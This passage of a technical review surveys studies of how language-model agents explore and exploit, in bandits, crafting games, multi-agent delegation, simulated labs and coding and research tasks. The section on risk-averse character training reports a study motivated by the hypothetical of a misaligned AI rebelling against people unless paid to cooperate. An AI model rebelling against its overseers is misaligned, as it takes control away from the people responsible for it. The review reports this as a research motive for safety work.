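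The untuned 7B model's lack of failures is also weak evidence of skill, since choosing arms at random would avoid them too. In the first 50 rounds, it picked the arm that looked best so far only 49% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for the tuned agents. It explored plenty but made poor use of what it learned. Training mainly corrected this weakness, with the side effect that the tuned agents sometimes gave up on the best arm.

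Gemma 2 2B started with the opposite problem. It tried too few arms, and training on rewards made it try slightly more. What fine-tuning teaches therefore seems to depend on what the starting model does badly. This comparison is not conclusive, though, because the two studies differ in many other ways, such as whether they used raw or summarised histories.

### How an average can hide the failure

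An invented example shows why average regret can favour an agent that sometimes fails completely. Suppose a "locking" agent finds the best arm at once in 80% of its runs and settles on a wrong one in the other 20%, losing 0.2 points per round. Its average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times T = 0.04\,T.$$

An exploring agent loses 5 points while trying all the arms properly, then always picks the best one. The two averages are equal after $T = 125$ rounds, when $0.04\,T = 5$.

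| Rounds | Locking agent, average regret | Locking agent, regret in a failed run | Exploring agent, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 125 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 300 | 12 | 60 | 5 |

A researcher who stopped at 50 rounds would prefer the locking agent. Comparing median regret would favor it even more, because its median regret is 0 however many rounds are run.

The same mistake can occur in training. With the raw and strategic rewards, Chen and colleagues discounted later rewards by 5% per round, so all future rounds together count for about as much as 20 immediate ones. With this discounting, the locking agent loses only 0.8 points on average, while the exploring agent loses about 4 if its 5-point loss is spread evenly over the first ten rounds. Training would therefore favour locking, even in a game that lasted for thousands of rounds. Chen and colleagues also kept the version of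 each model with the lowest cumulative regret, which again favours a good average.

The tests' 300 rounds were too few for the average to reveal the problem. The 7B agent with the algorithmic reward still earned slightly more than UCB, but it had little room to improve. Based on the published percentages, it picked the best arm in about 89% of rounds 51 to 300, and its six abandoned games cap it at about 91% in the second half. UCB was at about 83% and had more room to improve in a longer game.

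### A formula that gives up on arms

The written reasoning of the 7B agent with the algorithmic reward shows how it came to abandon arms. In 98% of its responses, it cited a version of UCB with a changed bonus:

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(N_t(a)+1\big)}{N_t(a)}}.$$

Unlike UCB's own bonus, this one depends only on that arm's pulls, so it stays fixed while the arm waits.

For example, with two arms and $C = 0.5$, the better arm might average only 0.3 over two unlucky pulls while the agent keeps pulling the other, which averages 0.8. Under the agent's formula, the better arm's score stays at 0.3 + 0.37 = 0.67. The other arm's score never falls below 0.8, so the agent never goes back. Under real UCB, the better arm's bonus grows to 0.67 after about 35 rounds, which raises its score to 0.97, enough for the agent to try it again.

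Chen and colleagues found the correct formula in responses from early in training, but the model often got the arithmetic wrong. They suspect that training discouraged use of the formula because of bad results that the arithmetic errors caused. The final agent still makes such errors. In one printed response, it gives an arm with two pulls a bonus of 0.549, which is the value before taking the square root. When the agent's choice departed from its own formula, it picked the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

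This is the most direct evidence that training did not fully teach exploration, because the agent had learned to reason about uncertainty but had lost the part of UCB that makes it return to neglected arms. The agent trained on bandits with rewards of 1 or 0 arrived at a different formula, with a bonus of $C/\sqrt{N_t(a)}$, that also lacks this part.

### Do the skills transfer?

The tuned agents kept their low regret over 300 rounds and generally did well on bandits with a different type of reward. They also handled ten arms, where the untuned 7B model settled too early on a bad one. Agents trained with raw or strategic rewards transferred less reliably than those trained with the algorithmic reward, and their worst runs got worse when the bandit's reward type changed.

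Supervised agents could fail badly in new tasks. After training on rewards of 1 and 0, the 7B agent had trouble adding negative numbers and often did not pick the arm it had scored highest. It failed to pick that arm in 78% of rounds in a task with noisier, normally distributed rewards. Lowering all average rewards by 1 raised the rate to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. The agent had learned to imitate UCB's procedure, but training had made it worse at the arithmetic that UCB requires.

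All the agents also struggled when the rewards became noisier but the gaps between arms stayed the same, a setting where giving up early hurts performance most. The raw-reward agent did slightly better there than the others.

An agent can also learn a trick that works only on the bandits it trained on. Chen and colleagues avoided training on tasks like the five-button bandit, in which the best button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. On such tasks, an agent could learn to try buttons in turn until one seems to give a reward more than half the time, without learning to compare them.

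Training on many different tasks should make such tricks less useful. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) used a method called PAPRIKA to tune Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that include twenty questions and a city-guessing game. Exploring in these games means asking questions that rule out many possibilities at once. Twenty yes-or-no questions can separate about a million objects if each one halves the list, whereas naming one object at a time rules out only twenty. The tuned model outperformed the original on a group of tasks left out of its training. The paper also tests it on a version of Wordle with words that aren't five letters long.

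Success on an unfamiliar kind of task is better evidence of a general skill than success on new bandits of a familiar kind. But it still doesn't separate the ability to ask informative questions from the ability to draw the right conclusions from the answers. Guiomar and colleagues found that longer reasoning mainly improved the conclusions, and training could have the same effect.

### Training an agent's attitude to risk

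Fine-tuning can also target a human-like trait directly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tuned two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to avoid risk. They hope that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would accept a modest payment for cooperating with people rather than take the risk of rebelling.

Their target is an exact degree of risk aversion, in which an amount of money $x$ has the utility

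$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01 \text{ per dollar}.$$

The sure amount worth as much as a gamble $X$ is then $-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\alpha X}]$. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, this is about $38, while the average payoff is $50. It stays below $70 however large the prize, so an agent with this utility would take a certain $70 over a coin toss for a billion dollars, which is far more cautious than most people would be.

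The training method was neither imitation of recorded choices nor learning from task rewards. Dhoot and colleagues wrote "constitutions", short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. A frozen copy of the model received a constitution in its prompt and served as the teacher, while the student answered the same open-ended questions without it. Training then reduced

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid c, x)}\right],$$

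where $y$ is the student's answer to question $x$, $c$ is the constitution, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_0$ the teacher. The loss is high when the student writes answers to which the teacher gives a low probability. The student thus learns to answer as if the constitution were always in its prompt. The questions covered 16 areas, such as personal finance and charity, but left out menus of two options with stated odds, so that the main tests would use an unfamiliar format.

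The Gemma models became nearly as risk-averse as their teachers, while the Qwen models changed much less. When Dhoot and colleagues altered the test format, for instance by hiding the decision in a longer task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models tuned directly on sample answers in the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of character training because it uses the best of twelve constitutions, and on the Gemma models direct tuning did as well or better. The largest Gemma student also became too cautious, and on gambles close to the point of indifference it rejected every one it should have accepted.

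These tests consist of single choices, so they leave open how a risk-averse agent would explore. In theory it should explore less. If the agent's belief about an arm is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this utility values one pull at

$$\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\sigma^2,$$

which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty where UCB adds a bonus. Training also made all four models favour immediate rewards more often in questionnaire items, and such a preference would discourage exploration too, because its benefits come later.

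The study shows that fine-tuning can change a model's attitude to risk. It provides little evidence about the biases that models share with people, because it doesn't compare gain and loss wordings of the same outcome or include irrelevant anchors. Schmied and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured how models played bandits and games, but did not compare framing or anchoring effects before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. In the nearest result, Gupta and colleagues found that reinforcement fine-tuning usually increased the influence of misleading cues, but those cues were suggested answers to quiz questions. An inexpensive, direct test would be to give a model the disaster scenarios, with gain and loss wordings, before and after it trains on bandit rewards.

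## Do bandit failures carry over to longer tasks and newer models?

The bandits in these experiments are much simpler than the work developers give to agents. Pulling an arm does not change which arms the agent can pull next, the reward comes immediately, the arms' names usually mean little, and there are rarely more than 20 arms. Longer tasks can differ in all of these ways, and each difference could make under-exploration more or less severe.

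In most longer tasks, an action changes the agent's situation. A bandit agent can try a neglected arm in any round, but an agent in a building has to walk to an unopened room. If the route takes ten correct moves with two options each, an agent moving at random gets there about once in 1,000 attempts, so occasional random moves no longer make up for a lack of deliberate exploration. But ordinary progress through a task may take an agent to new places even when it isn't trying to explore.

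Delayed effects can make a bad option look good at first, and an agent that settles early will then stick with it. But long tasks also produce late warnings, such as a failed software test, that may lead the agent to reconsider. Accurate background knowledge can replace much of the exploration, but if the knowledge is wrong, it can keep the agent from making necessary checks, as misleading labels did in bandits. When there are too many possible actions to try each one, language models may have an advantage because they can pick out promising options by name, as Harris and Slivkins found. However, an agent that stops exploring early also leaves far more options untried in such tasks.

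### Making new elements from old ones

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses Little Alchemy 2, a game with all four features. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time. Some pairs produce a new element, which the player can then use. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which only 3,452 (1.3%) produce anything. The rules never change, so repeating a failed pair is always a waste.

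Each model made 500 attempts per run, with its inventory and past attempts in the prompt.

| Player | Elements found on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The two reasoning models beat people, and the other three fell short. (The paper's abstract names only o1 as an exception, but its results also put DeepSeek-R1 significantly above people.)

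The human average of 42 comes from 29,493 players who made about 4.7 million attempts, or roughly 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before 500. That average seems to include those who stopped early. If so, people found more than GPT-4o in far fewer attempts, and part of the reasoning models' lead would come from playing longer.

Pan and colleagues also estimated what guided each choice. They measured uncertainty about an element $e$ as

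$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}},$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts and $t_e$ the number of times the player has used $e$. This is almost the same as UCB's bonus. Their other measure, empowerment, is the future usefulness of a choice. For elements $A$ and $B$ it is

$$E(A,B) = P(\text{success}) \sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\, E(i),$$

where $E(i)$ is the usefulness of element $i$. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. If usefulness were simply that count, a pair with a 10% chance of making "human" would be worth 8.3, and a pair certain to make "alien" only 1.

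People used both uncertainty and usefulness. Most models gave usefulness almost no weight, while o1 gave it more than people did. Raising the temperature made the models try little-used elements more often but did not increase the weight they gave to usefulness, and most of the extra new pairs produced nothing. Seeking novelty is therefore not enough to explore well in this game.

### Does the model decide too early?

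To explain why models neglected usefulness, Pan and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into separate components, to find the components that best matched uncertainty and usefulness. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the best match for usefulness was in layer 72 (0.55). The component that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has processed usefulness.

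This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A component in layer 1 can predict a choice without determining it, since the model produces its answer only after the last layer. Switching off the usefulness component made choices depend less on usefulness, so information from the late layers does reach the answer. The analysis did not include o1 or DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot show that reasoning corrects the order.

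DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning than GPT-4o, and its reasoning dealt more with past attempts and likely outcomes. The game has fixed rules and a full record, so some of its advantage could come from reading that record better. The heavy weight o1 gave to usefulness is better evidence that a reasoning model can direct its search well.

### Choosing which agent to ask

When an agent delegates work to other agents, each possible partner is an arm of the bandit. The agent has to learn each partner's ability and what information it has, and a partner's answers may change as it learns from others.

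Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, first tested a simple task in which an agent chose one of two partners to answer an arithmetic question in each of 50 rounds. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt gave the number of questions each partner had received and its record so far. Over 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one.

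The early commitment is clear, but it looks more important in this task than it is. Even if an agent gave each partner 25 questions, the better partner would be ahead in only about 72% of runs. Always choosing the worse partner results in an average of five fewer correct answers out of 50 than always choosing the better one.

A harder test used ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B that held different passages of text, only two of which were relevant to any given question. The holders of the relevant passages changed from question to question, so no partner was worth asking every time. The agents kept returning to the same partners, although they were prompted to balance exploration and exploitation, and their regret was higher than if they had chosen at random. This is a serious failure, but Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so the result may not apply to newer models.

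In another team, GPT-5 worked with three smaller models on difficult science questions and chose to ask Qwen2.5-7B 294 times out of 297. Choi and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5 settling early on an arbitrary favourite. But Qwen may have been the best of the three partners, so the strong preference alone does not show that GPT-5 made a mistake.

Regret fell when a program chose the partners with LinUCB, using features such as how much a partner's answer differed from the agent's. Choi and colleagues infer that prompting alone cannot fix the problem, but their comparison with a prompted agent doesn't establish this. Their proof that LinUCB eventually beats greedy choice covers only a case where the partners' abilities stay fixed.

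### Restarting a search

JafariRaviz and colleagues used a simple intervention to show early commitment in a task with states and delayed rewards. In their tree search, an agent can query only points next to ones it has already visited. Some branches start with high rewards and then stop improving, while others start low and end with the highest rewards. The researchers split a budget of 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result.

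One long run could make all the same queries, so an agent that searched optimally would gain nothing from the split. GPT-5's score nevertheless rose from 0.63 to 0.94, close to the simple program's 0.96. Restarts help when longer runs add little. For example, if an agent succeeds 15% of the time with 12 queries and 30% with 48, the chance that at least one of four short runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.15)^4 \approx 48\%.$$

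With four runs, GPT-5 gained almost nothing in the other two tasks. It was tested only with minimal reasoning, so these scores do not show the best it can do. More reasoning did not reliably help the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose score in the tree search fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

### Sixty measurements in a simulated laboratory

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, a preprint from the company Xstendyl, tested newer models on a research-like task. The agent looks for the most valuable of 160,000 four-letter codes and has 15 rounds of four measurements. Each measurement has a random error of about 7%. The agent can use a measurement to test a new code or re-test an old one, and at the end it names its best code. The program accepts only 7% of codes, and the agent loses the measurement after four rejections in a row.

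Since the program holds every code's true value, the final loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$v^* - v_{\text{pick}} = \underbrace{(v^* - v_{\text{measured}})}_{\text{exploration loss}} + \underbrace{(v_{\text{measured}} - v_{\text{pick}})}_{\text{selection loss}}.$$

Here $v^*$ is the highest value of any code, $v_{\text{measured}}$ is the highest true value among the codes the agent measured, and $v_{\text{pick}}$ is the value of its final choice. An earlier study, *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), divided missing reward in a similar way and found that more capable models tended to explore better.

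The table gives results for artificial values and for real data on the protein GB1, with names scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The best possible pick is worth 8.76 in both. The simple rule tries one-letter changes to its best code so far.

| Chooser | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
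| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 explored too little. On GB1, the Gemini agent measured an average of only 3.9 different codes, and the DeepSeek agent only 2.4. When Karim and Keon removed all error from the readings, which makes re-testing pointless, these three models still used half to nearly all of their measurements to re-test codes.

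Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the artificial values about as widely as the simple rule but often picked a code because of one lucky reading. Its final pick was based on a single reading in 78% of runs, even though it reasoned for over 16,000 tokens in one round. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the simple rule on GB1, where its lead is uncertain, but worse on the artificial values. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best.

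Karim and Keon also tested possible causes. A running summary of the readings, which had helped GPT-4, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of ten promising untried codes sharply reduced re-testing in all three over-testing models and raised the final picks of two of them on GB1 by more than 3 points. Karim and Keon conclude that these models run out of new codes worth trying.

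Rejections may also have contributed. On the artificial values, about 26% of the codes one letter away from a working code also work, so four random guesses among them all fail about $0.74^4 \approx 30\%$ of the time. A re-test is never rejected. Neither explanation applies to an ordinary bandit, where the prompt lists every arm and the agent can always pull any of them. Similar early commitment can therefore have different causes in different tasks.

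### Text worlds, websites, code and research

Other work supports the idea that agents under-explore changing environments. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in three text-based worlds, with no task to complete, and counted how many important places, objects and states they found. Current models fell far short of finding them all. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that agents' gaps in knowledge came more from not exploring than from failing to retrieve what they had seen. It attributes this to developers optimising agents to finish tasks in few steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, used partly hidden grid maps to measure exploration and exploitation errors separately from the agents' actions alone. Leading models struggled in different ways, reasoning models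 did better, and small changes to the scaffold improved both exploration and exploitation.

A web agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to exploration. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right answer on a programming forum but missed the button to vote for it. The same agent did fail at exploration on another site, where it operated every control correctly but skipped a filter and so chose the wrong project.

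Failures in software tasks are similarly hard to interpret. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) defines premature commitment as editing or submitting code before examining the relevant evidence. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes failing agents that kept making plausible repairs to the wrong cause. This looks like staying on a bad arm, but the agent may have misunderstood the fault. Step counts are not enough to tell the two apart. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), where agents recreate existing software, DeepSeek averaged 168 exploration steps and Kimi 134, compared with 59 to 103 for the other systems. DeepSeek and Kimi also had the best results, but the study warns against reading the link as causal and against judging exploration by any single measure.

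The longest and least controlled test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents tried several directions at first, but both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of the money unspent. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures. Early commitment and poor judgement about what would count as a good answer probably both contributed, but two projects are too few to separate their effects.

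### Which models the bandit studies cover

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 |
| Nie and colleagues | Gemma, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro |
| Schmied and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 |
| *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* | GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
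| *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* | DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 |
| Harris and Slivkins | Several, up to GPT-5.2 (exploitation only) |
| Austin and colleagues | Qwen3, OLMo 3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4, GPT-5 |

GPT-5 also commits early, as GPT-4 did, at least with two partners and a small gap between them. There seems to be no published plain bandit test of the newest frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, though one may have gone unnoticed. How well they explore in bandits is therefore unknown, and high scores on general benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both highly capable, but with 60 measurements each, one re-tested far too much and the other too little.
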